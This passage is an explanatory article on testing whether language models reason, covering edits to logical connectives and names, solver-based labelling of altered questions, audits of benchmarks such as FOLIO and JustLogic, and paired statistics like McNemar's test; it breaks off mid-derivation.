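# Changing Logical Connectives and Swapping Variables to Test Whether Language Models Reason

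## What the tests try to distinguish, and the logic behind them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Such models can answer questions like those in logic textbooks, which give a few facts and rules in plain English and ask what follows from them. Researchers test this ability by changing an "or" to an "and" in a question, restating a rule in a logically equivalent form, or renaming the people. They then work out the correct answer to the altered question and check whether the model's answer has changed or stayed the same accordingly.

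Researchers run these tests because a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. The model may have combined the rule with the facts, or it may have relied on a pattern in the wording that happens to accompany the right answer. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) point out in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that researchers mostly judge reasoning from behaviour because the inner workings of large models remain hard to interpret. The survey leaves open whether the models follow anything like a human reasoning procedure, but it describes one relevant kind of failure, in which performance looks adequate but proves unstable when a question changes slightly.

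A regularity of this sort is a shortcut, a feature of the wording or the dataset that lets a model predict the answer without following the logic. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated the problem with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing on pictures without it, because it had learned position rather than shape. Scores on the ordinary test pictures could not have revealed this, since position, shape and even the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all predict the same answers there. A test item can help separate these explanations if they predict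 different answers on it, and a well-chosen change to a logic question produces such an item.

### Entailment and the connectives

Anyone who alters a logic question needs to know the correct answer to the new version. This answer, called the gold label, depends on whether the premises entail the conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are all true. Equivalently, *forall x*, a free introductory textbook (Magnus, Button and colleagues, 2025), defines entailment as the absence of a counterexample, which is a case where the premises are all true and the conclusion is not.

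The gold label is True if the premises entail the statement in question, False if they entail its negation, and Unknown if they entail neither. Unknown is not a third way for the world to be. Ben either cooks or does not; the premises may simply fail to settle which. (Contradictory premises entail every statement along with its negation, so the three labels make sense only for premises that can all be true together.)

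Connectives are the words that join or negate statements. For any two statements A and B, a truth table gives the value of the compound in each of the four possible cases:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

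"Or" is inclusive here, so both parts can be true, unlike in the "soup or salad" of a restaurant menu. The column for "if A then B" is the one that surprises people, and Magnus and colleagues admit that "conditionals are a mess". A conditional is false only when its if-part is true and its then-part is false. When the if-part is false, the conditional is true whether or not the then-part is, so it gives no information about the then-part. Conditionals in ordinary speech often suggest more. Children who hear that they will get no dessert unless they eat their greens reasonably expect dessert once they have eaten them, but the logical conditional allows them to eat their greens and still get none.

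Truth tables leave simple statements whole, but describing renaming and swapping requires breaking them into parts. A predicate is an expression like "is tired", which becomes a statement when combined with a name. A constant is a name for one particular thing, such as "Ana". A variable is a placeholder, like the x in "for every x, if x is tired, then x sleeps"; everyday English usually uses a word like "someone" or "anyone" instead. Logicians write tired(Ana) for the statement "Ana is tired" and tired(x) for the pattern "x is tired", where x has not been filled in.

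Research on language models uses "variable" more loosely than logic does. *RobustLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022), a collection of altered logic questions, applies the word to the names of people in its statements, which are strictly constants. The distinction matters slightly because replacing x with y throughout a rule leaves its meaning unchanged, whereas replacing "Ana" with "Clara" produces a claim of the same logical form about a different person.

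### Ana and Ben

One small question is enough to show how the various changes work:

*If Ana is tired or hungry, Ben cooks. Ana is tired. Does Ben cook?*

Given that Ana is tired, four situations remain, depending on whether she is also hungry and whether Ben cooks. The table shows whether the rule is true in each of them, first as it stands and then with "and" in place of "or":

| Ana is hungry | Ben cooks | Rule with "or" | Rule with "and" |
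|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true |
| yes | no | false | false |
| no | yes | true | true |
| no | no | false | true |

The original rule excludes both situations in which Ben does not cook, so the gold label is True. The version with "and" excludes only one of them. Ana may be tired but not hungry, and then the rule does not determine whether Ben cooks, so the label becomes Unknown.

Adding the premise "Ana is hungry" leaves only the top two rows, and either version of the rule eliminates the one in which Ben does not cook. Changing "or" to "and" now leaves the label at True. Whether changing a connective changes the answer therefore depends on the other premises as well as on the connective.

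A conditional also has a contrapositive, which exchanges its two parts and negates both. For the original rule, this is "If Ben does not cook, Ana is neither tired nor hungry". Both sentences are false only when Ana is tired or hungry and Ben does not cook, so they are equivalent and the label stays True. But the wording differs considerably, with the order reversed, two negations added and "or" removed.

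Names can change in two ways. In consistent renaming, a new name replaces an old one throughout. If "Clara" replaces "Ana" in both sentences, the label stays True. In a role swap, two names change places in the rule alone. Swapping Ana and Ben gives "If Ben is tired or hungry, Ana cooks. Ana is tired. Does Ben cook?" The label is now Unknown because nothing connects Ana's tiredness with Ben's cooking. Exchanging the two names in the rule, the fact and the question would be another consistent renaming, and the answer would again be True.

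### Two demands on a reasoner

Anything that reasons from premises must change its answer when a variation affects whether the conclusion follows, and keep its answer otherwise. The amount of changed text does not determine which response is correct. Replacing a rule with its contrapositive rewrites the whole rule but should not change the answer, while substituting one word can change the correct answer from True to Unknown.

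| Meaning of the premises | Gold label | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Contrapositive of the rule; "Clara" for "Ana" everywhere | Keep the answer |
| Same | Changed | Impossible | None |
| Changed | Same | "Or" to "and", with "Ana is hungry" as a further premise | Keep the answer |
| Changed | Changed | "Or" to "and", without that premise; Ana and Ben exchanged in the rule alone | Change the answer |

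Renaming does not strictly keep the meaning, since the sentences are now about Clara, but it is grouped with the edits that do because it leaves every logical relation between the sentences intact. If the question stays the same, replacing the premises with equivalent ones cannot change the label. This follows from the definition of entailment, because equivalent premises are true in exactly the same situations, so any counterexample to one set is also a counterexample to the other. An edit is label-preserving if it keeps the label, whether or not it keeps the meaning, and label-altering if it changes the label.

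Label-preserving edits are convenient because the correct answer carries over from the original question, but a program can pass a test made up only of such edits without reasoning. Suppose a program answers True whenever a fact in the question also appears, negated or not, in a rule that mentions the statement asked about, and otherwise answers Unknown. This program ignores "and", "or", "not" and "if", yet it correctly answers True to the original question, the contrapositive, the version about Clara, and the "and" version in which Ana is both tired and hungry.

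Suppose a model gives the same answer to any two questions that differ only in their logical connectives. Only edits that change the correct answer can reveal this, because the model then can't get both questions in a pair right. If the correct answer stays the same, the model gets both right or both wrong, so its accuracy is the same on the altered questions as on the originals and it appears perfectly robust.

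A model can also pass some label-altering edits without reasoning. If it answered True whenever it found "or" and Unknown whenever it found "and", it would get the original question and its "and" version right, and would fail only when Ana was hungry too. Role swaps test for a different weakness. The program described above handles the exchange of Ana and Ben correctly because it matches whole statements and does not find "Ana is tired" in the swapped rule. A cruder program that checked only whether the same words were present would wrongly answer True.

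### Origins of the tests

Concern about shortcuts became widespread in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid workers a sentence and asked them to write three more, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple text classifier only the sentences the workers had written, without the original sentences. The classifier chose the correct label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, while always choosing the most common label would score 34% and 35%.

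The workers' habits had left clues, which the paper calls annotation artefacts. People who had to contradict a sentence often negated it, so words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" helped predict the label. Negation, one of the connectives that a logic test is supposed to examine, had become a shortcut. DIIN, one of the strong inference models of the time, scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Deleting the items with these clues doesn't solve the problem, because without the contradictions that contain "no", the word points to the other two labels instead. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, later built a set of examples on which simple heuristics, such as relying on the words two sentences share, often fail. BERT, then a leading language model, did very poorly on it.

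*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, in which a program labels the answers instead of a person. The program generates random facts and rules in logical notation, derives all their consequences, and then turns them into English. In one example, Bob is big, big people are rough and rough people are green, so Bob is green. After training on such questions, the language model RoBERTa answered 99% of new ones correctly.

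Clark and colleagues then deleted sentences one at a time from questions whose answer was True. When the proof did not need the deleted sentence, RoBERTa kept its answer over 99% of the time. When the proof did need it, the answer should have changed to False, but it changed in only 81% of about 20,500 cases. These errors are hard to see in the headline accuracy. The paper expressly leaves open whether the model was "reasoning".

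RuleTaker had no "Unknown" label. It treated anything the premises could not prove as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. Under this assumption, the answer to the "and" version of the question about Ben would be False. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) used a later version of RuleTaker, by Tafjord, Mishra and Clark, that does not make this assumption.

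Two other works of 2020 turned the demands into general methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which borrows from software testing. Its invariance tests make changes that should not change the answer, and its directional tests make changes that should change it in a known way. One task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. RoBERTa failed 9.4% of the tests that put the same new name into both questions, and 30.1% of those that changed a name in only one, which should make the questions different. It failed every test built on pairs that swap two people's roles, such as "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?"

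Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked the people who build datasets to edit their own test items by hand, in small ways that typically change the gold label. A model passes the resulting contrast set only if it gets every item right. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues also warned that contrast sets can only reveal failures, not confirm success, because nobody can label every possible edit.

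They preferred hand editing because a program that could reliably change the label of ordinary prose would usually have to be able to do the task already. Logic questions largely avoid this difficulty, since a solver (a program that computes what follows from formal statements) can work out the new label. Sanyal and colleagues later applied the idea of contrast sets to rules containing "and", "or" and "not".

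## Writing altered questions and fixing their correct answers

A solver works with formulas rather than English sentences. Researchers who alter logic questions therefore usually edit a formal version and translate the result back, in six steps:

1. Take a question that has a formula for each sentence, or write the formulas.
2. Change one formula, for instance by replacing "or" with "and".
3. Let a solver compute the gold label of the edited question.
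4. Keep the question if its new label suits the test, and otherwise discard it.
5. Turn the edited formula back into English (back-translation).
6. Check that the new sentence means the same as the new formula.

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) followed all six steps in *Beyond Surface Forms* to study edited connectives. One source was FOLIO, a collection of questions handwritten by students and researchers, with a formula for every sentence. For two other collections, Logical Deduction (puzzles about the order of objects) and AR-LSAT (questions from the American law school admission test), language models supplied the formulas. The first step already eliminated questions, since only 117 from FOLIO had formulas that the solver could use, some of them after manual correction.

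Some edits don't make sense in English. FOLIO's formulas often use "and" to give a thing's type, as in "x is a game and x is The Legend of Zelda". Replacing this "and" with "or" produces a claim nobody would make, so Thatikonda and colleagues never changed "and" to "or" in FOLIO.

### How a solver finds the label

*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) details the third step. The solver first checks that the premises can all be true together. It then looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the statement is false. If there is none, the label is True. Next it looks for a situation in which the premises and the statement are all true. If there is none, the label is False. If it finds both situations, the label is Unknown.

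For the question about Ana and Ben, the solver needs to search only the four situations in which Ana is tired. It reaches the labels already given for "or" and "and", and two further variants of the question lead to False and to a contradiction:

| Premises | Can they be true if Ben does not cook? | Can they be true if Ben cooks? | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with "or"; Ana is tired | No | Yes | True |
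| Rule with "and"; Ana is tired | Yes, if Ana is not hungry | Yes | Unknown |
| Rule with "or", but ending "Ben does not cook"; Ana is tired | Yes | No | False |
| Rule with "or"; Ana is tired; Ben does not cook | No | No | None, so discard |

The last row shows why the check for contradictions has to come first. A solver that skipped it and ran only the first search would label the question True. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, found this problem in a system that calls a prover whenever a language model answers Unknown. The prover changed 378 answers, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52, the formulas contradicted one another, and all 41 answers became True because the system tried to prove the statement before its negation.

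For questions built only from connectives, a program can determine the correct label by checking every possible situation. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked all 7,000 of their computer-generated questions this way and found that 6,972 had the correct label. Rules about "everyone" or "something" can have infinitely many situations, so solvers such as Prover9 and Z3 search for a proof or a contradiction instead. No method settles every question of this kind. If a solver runs out of time, the test set should not label the question Unknown, because the solver has not shown that Unknown is the correct answer.

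### Translating back into English

The edited formula doesn't determine the wording of the new sentence. In Logical Deduction, changing "less than" to "greater than" may mean replacing "left" with "right" in one puzzle and "older" with "newer" in another, so a fixed substitution fails. Thatikonda and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025, the edited formula and the original sentence, presented the sentence as a mistake, and asked for a correction that changed as little as possible. This keeps the edit from becoming a paraphrase. If the whole sentence changed, it would be unclear whether a model failed because of the logic or the new wording.

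Three annotators then compared 90 of the new sentences with their formulas, and a majority accepted 89. That is a good result, but a sample of 90 can't rule out an error rate of around 6%. In the rejected case, the translation exposed a mistake from the first step, where the original FOLIO formula had misrepresented its own sentence.

### Who writes the questions

Editing existing questions takes little work, but the edited versions keep any flaws in the originals. The quality of the originals depends largely on how they were produced.

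Writing questions by hand is slow. *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports 980 hours of work for 1,430 questions, or about 41 minutes each. The questions read like English and use 4,351 different words, compared with 101 in RuleTaker, whose questions come from templates. A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "Every A is B", which a program can fill any number of times with almost no effort. JustLogic has a larger vocabulary because Chen and colleagues filled their templates with sentences from a database of general facts, but the combinations are odd, as in the premise "either relics are artifacts or dogs are capable of barking".

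A language model writes more fluently than a template, but it can't be trusted with the logic. GPT-4 wrote both the sentences and the formulas in MALLS, a collection of single sentences paired with logical formulas. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 items from the part of MALLS that its creators said humans had checked, and found that 42 had a wrong formula.

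In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a language model and a symbolic prover to produce a collection called ProverQA. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, invented a short background story. A program then built the argument backwards from its conclusion, using Prover9 to work out which facts had to be true, and the model put each formula into words that suited the story. Working backwards avoids premises that are unconnected or contradict one another, a common fault of random generation.

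| Method | Cost | Naturalness | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (FOLIO) | About 41 minutes a question | High | Wrong formulas, some wrong labels |
| Templates (RuleTaker, JustLogic) | Almost nothing | Low, or grammatical but odd | Few wrong labels, but telltale patterns in the wording |
| Language model alone (MALLS) | Low | High | Very many wrong formulas |
| Language model and solver (ProverQA) | Low | High | Sentences that say less, or something else, than their formulas |

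### When the English and the formula disagree

A solver computes the correct answer from the formula, but the model under test is given a sentence. If that sentence can be read a second way, the model can reason perfectly and still be marked wrong.

"Or" is the most obvious case. If a reader takes the rule about Ben to mean "tired or hungry, but not both", the answer is Unknown rather than True, because Ana may be both, and then nothing about Ben follows from the rule. In this question, reading "or" exclusively changes the label in the same way as replacing it with "and".

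Existing datasets also differ on whether "or" allows both options to be true. In FOLIO, "either … or" always rules out both being true, while in JustLogic the same phrase allows it. Schoelkopf and colleagues sometimes added "or both" to a plain "or", but otherwise left the model to work out which sense they meant. ProverQA often adds "but not both". In one of its questions without that phrase, everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves, and Michelle thinks outside the box but cannot express herself. These statements contradict each other if "or" is inclusive, but on the intended exclusive reading they imply that Michelle also brings joy to adults. Canoğlu and Qara traced a wrong answer to this "or".

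"If" causes similar trouble when readers take it to mean "if and only if", as children do with the greens and the dessert. If the fact about Ana becomes "Ana is neither tired nor hungry", the correct label is Unknown, but someone who thinks Ben cooks only when she is tired or hungry will answer False. Definitions are easily read this way. Brunello and colleagues cite a sentence that calls an organisation non-profit if it meets certain conditions, which most people would take as a full definition.

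The word "not" can make a sentence ambiguous when it is unclear how much of the sentence it negates. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, use the premise "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" in PrOntoQA, another dataset generated from templates. They mean that no carnivore is herbivorous, so if Fae is a carnivore, "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. But the premise can also mean that not all carnivores are herbivorous, and then nothing follows about Fae. An edit that adds or removes "not" should therefore produce a sentence with only one reading, such as "No carnivore is herbivorous".

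Facts that readers take for granted can also be missing from the premises. In a ProverQA question about an animal called Forest, the label True depends on a rule about snakes, but no premise says that Forest is a snake, so readers have to assume it. In a FOLIO question, readers must not fill the gap. The.question places Beijing in northern China and asks whether it is in southern China, and the gold label is Unknown because no premise says that the two regions don't overlap. Someone who uses common sense gets the first question right and the second wrong. Schoelkopf and colleagues tried to avoid such gaps by adding the missing knowledge as premises, for instance that a place inside a region is also inside any larger region containing it, but they evidently missed some.

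### Errors in the source questions

FOLIO is the best-studied case, because several groups have audited it:

| Audit | Questions | Labels wrong or in conflict with the formulas | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LINC*, 2023 | 204, validation | 8 (3.9%) | 14 with malformed or mismatched formulas |
| Ni and colleagues, March 2026 | 203, validation | 1.5% | 19.2% unresolved |
| Ni and colleagues, March 2026 | 1,001, training | 3.8% | 30.4% unresolved |
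| Brunello and colleagues, June 2026 | 202, validation | 17 (8.4%) | See below |

*LINC* (2023), which introduced a system that translates questions into logic for a prover, dropped the 22 faulty questions. The two 2026 audits' estimates of how many labels are wrong differ by a factor of more than five, probably largely because their methods differ. When the solver's answer conflicted with the label, Ni and colleagues had language models repair the formulas until the solver produced the expected label. This biases the results toward the existing labels, and it left nearly a fifth of the validation questions undecided. Brunello and colleagues produced the better estimate by having two reviewers trained in logic read the questions and cross-check each other's work.

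They also found a wrong formula in 42.5% of the 275 entries they reviewed, and an ambiguous sentence in 17.8%. An entry can be a whole set of about six premises, and a single wrong formula makes the whole entry count as wrong. The reviewers estimate that around 82% of individual sentences have a correct formula. For altered questions, the count by entry is the relevant one, because the solver, Z3, uses all the premises at once. With the original formulas, Z3's label differed from FOLIO's in 18% of cases.

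A FOLIO question about the restaurant chain Subway has the wrong label. The premises establish that Subway does not receive many negative reviews, and that some restaurants without take-out service do. FOLIO labels the conclusion "Subway does not provide take-out service" as False. That would follow if all restaurants without take-out service received many negative reviews, but the premise covers only some of them, and Canoğlu and Qara confirmed with Z3 that the answer is Unknown. An incorrect formula may also lead to a wrong label. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) links one wrong label to the formula for a single premise, and lists six more questions with similar faults. Thatikonda and colleagues also found wrong labels in AR-LSAT, and corrected 6 among the 224 questions they could translate.

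Running the solver on the unedited questions first, and setting aside any whose label it does not reproduce, catches many errors but not all. A wrong formula may be irrelevant to the original argument and affect the answer only after an edit. People therefore still need to read the questions, although they can start with the suspicious ones. When Brunello and colleagues used a language model to flag doubtful formulas, reviewers had to read fewer than 20% of the entries to bring the share of correct ones to 90%. Without the flags, they would have had to read over 76%.

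### How the construction can give the answer away

A question with a correct label and unambiguous wording can still be useless if the way it was made reveals the answer. Chen and colleagues looked for such leaks in their own benchmark, JustLogic, and published what they found.

Each JustLogic question gives a paragraph of premises and a statement to judge as True, False or Unknown. When the answer is True or False, the statement is the paragraph's conclusion or its negation, so its content appears in the paragraph. When the answer is Unknown, the generator took the statement from elsewhere. A simple rule can exploit this by answering Unknown if the statement's content does not occur in the paragraph, and otherwise using the negating phrases to choose between True and False. Using only the visible text, the rule gets 71.8% right. With the generator's symbol table, which records the statement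 behind each phrase, it gets 79.6% right. Seven of the ten language models that Chen and colleagues tested did worse than that.

The wording of the statements was a second leak. The generator put nearly all True and False statements into a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true", but only 37.9% of the Unknown ones. A classifier given only the statements, without the premises, scored 63.2%, compared with 35.0% for always giving the most common answer.

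Two common checks would have missed all this. A classifier that counted the words in the paragraph and statement together scored only 37.0%. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 33.7% when asked to answer from general knowledge without the premises, which is no better than guessing. It scored 40.0% on FOLIO. The GPT-4 test detects answers that a model already knows, but not patterns peculiar to the dataset, which a model can learn only from examples. Detecting those patterns requires training a classifier.

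To find out how much the leak mattered, Chen and colleagues scored the models again on only the questions that the simple rule got wrong. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, fell from 88.8% to 83.2%, and DeepSeek R1, from 2025, fell from 80.9% to 66.2%. The human participants rose from 73.0% to 77.8%. The models may have dropped because they had used the shortcut, because the remaining questions are harder in other ways, or both. The human participants evidently did not depend on the shortcut.

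Saparov and He found and removed a similar leak from PrOntoQA in 2022. In an early version, a question might say that Sally is a cat and ask whether Sally is a vertebrate. Only one sentence in the premises mentioned vertebrates, either "Every mammal is a vertebrate" or its negation. A model could answer by checking whether that sentence contained "not" and ignoring everything about cats and mammals. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, gave the right answer almost every time. Saparov and He then added a distractor, an irrelevant sentence such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate". The premises now contained both a positive and a negative sentence about vertebrates, so a model had to work out which one applied to Sally.

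Edits can both remove and create leaks. In the "and" version of the question about Ben, the label is Unknown although the rule in the question still mentions Ben's cooking, so JustLogic's simple rule would get it wrong. But "and" can itself become a sign that the answer is Unknown, so the test set also needs "and" questions whose answer is True. Its makers also need to repeat the shortcut checks on the altered questions alone.

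### Keeping the labels in balance

Edits that change labels tend to change them in one direction, because they weaken or strengthen the premises. Changing "or" to "and" in the if-part of a rule weakens the rule, because it now applies in fewer situations. Whatever follows from the weaker premises also follows from the stronger ones, so the edit can turn True or False into Unknown but can never turn Unknown into True or False. Making the same change in a fact, from "Ana is tired or hungry" to "Ana is tired and hungry", strengthens the premises. Unknown may then become True or False, while a True or False label stays the same unless the premises now contradict one another.

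A researcher might start with 300 questions, 100 for each of three labels, weaken a rule in each, and keep only the questions whose label changes. Every altered question in the final set would then be Unknown. A program that always answers Unknown would score 0% on the original versions of those questions and 100% on the altered versions.

Real models have milder biases, but these are large enough to distort a comparison. On JustLogic, GPT-4o-mini (2024) correctly answered 94.3% of the Unknown questions, 32.7% of the False ones and 25.3% of the True ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be about 51%. If 60% of the questions were Unknown and the rest were evenly split, its accuracy would be about 68%, with no change in how the model reasons. A bias can also make a model look worse. When Ni and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash reason step by step through a cleaned version of FOLIO,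 it correctly answered 89% of the True questions but only 44% of the False ones. Edits that changed the correct answer from True to False could therefore lower its score by about 45 points, even if it treated edited and unedited questions the same way.

With three labels, an edit can change the correct answer in six ways. The cleanest remedy is to include equal numbers of each, using edits that strengthen premises as well as edits that weaken them, but this takes many questions. Thatikonda and colleagues obtained 50 label-altering edits from FOLIO, which would be about eight for each kind of change if divided evenly. With so few, it is more practical to report accuracy separately for each label and to compare the altered questions with unedited ones that have the same label.

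### Checking someone else's test set

- Does a solver reproduce the labels of the unedited questions from their formulas?
- Did the makers check for contradictory premises after each edit, and did they keep timeouts apart from Unknown?
- Do the questions or the instructions say whether "or" includes both, and does each "not" have only one reading?
- Can a careful reader reach the label from the stated premises, without adding or suspending common knowledge?
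- How many back-translated sentences did people read, and did they also compare the original sentences with their formulas?
- How well does a classifier do if it sees only the statement, and how well does a simple matching rule do? Are there separate figures for the altered questions?
- How many questions went from each label to each other label, and what was the accuracy for each?
- Are the questions public, along with the number discarded and the reasons?

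## Measuring the effect: paired comparisons and random variation

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and an altered version of each, once apiece. Sorting the pairs by whether the model got each version right gives four groups:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 150 | 24 | 174 |
| Original wrong | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

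The model's accuracy falls from 87% on the original questions to 81% on the edited ones. Its answer changes from right to wrong in 24 pairs and from wrong to right in 12, so 36 pairs, or 18%, change in total. The six-point drop reflects only the net loss of 12 questions, because the gains offset half of the losses.

The two accuracies alone don't determine how many answers flipped in each direction. Totals of 174 and 162 correct answers could result from as few as 12 flips, all from right to wrong, or as many as 64, with 38 from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right.

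Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions about people standing in a line, with premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The altered versions restated some premises in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffled the order of the premises. Of about 1,800 pairs of original and altered questions, 278 went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right, about a third of the pairs in total. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, the model's overall scores were similar, at 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the altered versions.

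### McNemar's test

A paired comparison tests whether a drop in accuracy from 87% to 81% could be due to chance by comparing the result on each edited question with the result on its original. A hard question usually stays hard after an edit, and comparing within pairs removes that shared difficulty from the calculation. The usual way to compare two percentages ignores the pairing and treats them as coming from separate sets of questions. For these figures it gives a p-value of 0.10, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up 10% of the time if the edit had no effect on accuracy.

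The statistician McNemar published the standard paired test in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether compressing a language model has made it worse. The test leaves out the 164 pairs with the same result before and after the edit, because they add nothing to the difference in accuracy, and uses only the 36 flips. If the edit does not affect accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss.

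In 36 tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 18 and the standard deviation is half the square root of 36, which is 3. Only 12 flips went from wrong to right, two standard deviations too few. In general:

z = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / √(all flips) = (12 − 24) / √36 = −2.0

On a normal curve, the probability of a value at least this far from zero in either direction is 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But the normal curve only approximates coin tosses. The exact probability of 12 or fewer heads in 36 tosses is 0.033, and doubling it to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 0.065. The same data are therefore significant by the approximate test but not by the exact one.

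Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, show that the exact version is too conservative. They examined 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, where a test with a threshold of 0.05 should give a false positive at most 5% of the time. The exact version's false positive rate averaged 2.0%, while the normal approximation's sometimes exceeded 5%, by at most 0.4 percentage points. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, whose rate never exceeded 5%. It subtracts the probability of the observed split (here 0.018) from the exact p-value, giving 0.047.

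Researchers should choose a version before they see the results. The choice matters less than it seems in this example, because all three versions indicate borderline evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the drop, 0.2 to 11.8 points, shows this more clearly.

McNemar's test is now common in this field. *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), for example, used it to study the effect of changing names. But it tests only for a net change in accuracy. GPT-5-mini had 278 flips one way and 314 the other, so the test finds no significant difference. Taking that result as evidence that the model is stable would be badly misleading, because 592 answers flipped.

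### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | In the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Accuracy on the altered versions minus accuracy on the originals | −6 points | Flips that cancel out |
| Flip rate | Share of pairs with exactly one version right | 18% | The direction of the flips; pairs with both versions wrong |
| Disagreement rate | Share of equivalent pairs with two different answers | 18% to 25% | Whether the answers are right |
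| Accuracy on both versions | Share of pairs with both versions right | 75% | Whether the other pairs flipped or were wrong twice |

The disagreement rate is a range because there are three possible answers. If the gold label is True and the model answers False and then Unknown, both answers are wrong, but they still disagree. This may have happened in any number of the 14 pairs that the model got wrong twice, from none to all of them. When a question allows only two answers, as in Jiang and Zhai's test, the flip rate and the disagreement rate for equivalent pairs are the same.

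A low disagreement rate can come from answers that are consistent but wrong. *Hob-VL* (2026), a benchmark of logical expressions about images, points out that a model always giving the same one of two equally common labels never disagrees with itself, yet gets both versions right in only half the pairs. Jiang and Zhai saw a similar result in an earlier version of their test. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gave matching answers to between 91% and 98% of pairs about lines of 8 to 32 people, but its accuracy was about 50% because it answered "yes" to nearly everything.

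Label-altering edits need different treatment because the model should change its answer. Suppose half the edits turn True into Unknown, the other half turn Unknown into True, and a model always answers True. It scores 50% on both the originals and the altered versions, so the accuracy difference is zero. McNemar's test also shows no difference, because as many pairs go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. But the flip rate is 100%, since correctness changes in every pair, and the model gets both versions right in 0% of pairs.

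Accuracy on both versions is the best single figure for most purposes. The full table of four counts is better still, because readers can calculate every measure from it except the disagreement rate. Readers also need the table because papers define their terms differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of reworded arithmetic problems, counts only changes from right to wrong as flips, so by its definition the flip rate in the example would be 12%.

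### Run-to-run variation

Language models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Some of the 36 flips might have happened even if the researcher had asked the original questions twice.

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly with probability p each time. The probability that it is right and then wrong is p(1 − p), and the probability that it is wrong and then right is the same. The result therefore changes with probability 2p(1 − p):

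| Probability of a correct answer | Probability that the result changes on repetition |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.50 | 50% |

A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would show a flip rate of 18% even with no edit. Overall accuracy does not determine how much variation to expect. A model with 87% accuracy might get the same 87% of questions right every time, so that no results change on repetition. If it instead had an 87% chance on every question, about 23% of the results would change. Measuring this variation requires asking the same questions again.

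The share of answers that change when a model repeats the same questions varies widely. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), between 0.7% and 2.7% of outcomes ever changed when models repeated the same tasks. When Jiang and Zhai repeated their original questions, 3.6% of GPT-4.1's answers changed and 24.9% of GPT-5-mini's. Newer models can also give different answers on a repeat. In a retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one group the first time and 8 the second time. The totals were similar, but its verdict had changed on 7 of the 18 items. In the other groups its verdicts hardly changed.

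The simplest correction is to subtract the rate of disagreement on repeated questions from the rate on altered ones. GPT-5-mini gave different answers on 32.9% of the altered pairs and GPT-4.1 on 12.1%, but after subtraction the figures are similar, at 8.0 and 8.5 percentage points. Most of the apparent gap between the two models therefore comes from variation in their answers to unchanged questions.

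### Why the altered questions need repeating too

Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original questions, and they note that a model may be less certain about the altered ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, also measured their baseline, 2.6% for the model Qwen3-Next-80B, on the originals. A little algebra shows what this leaves out. Let p be the probability of a correct answer to the original question and q the probability for the altered one. If the answers are independent, the pair flips with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two repetition rates, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), gives:

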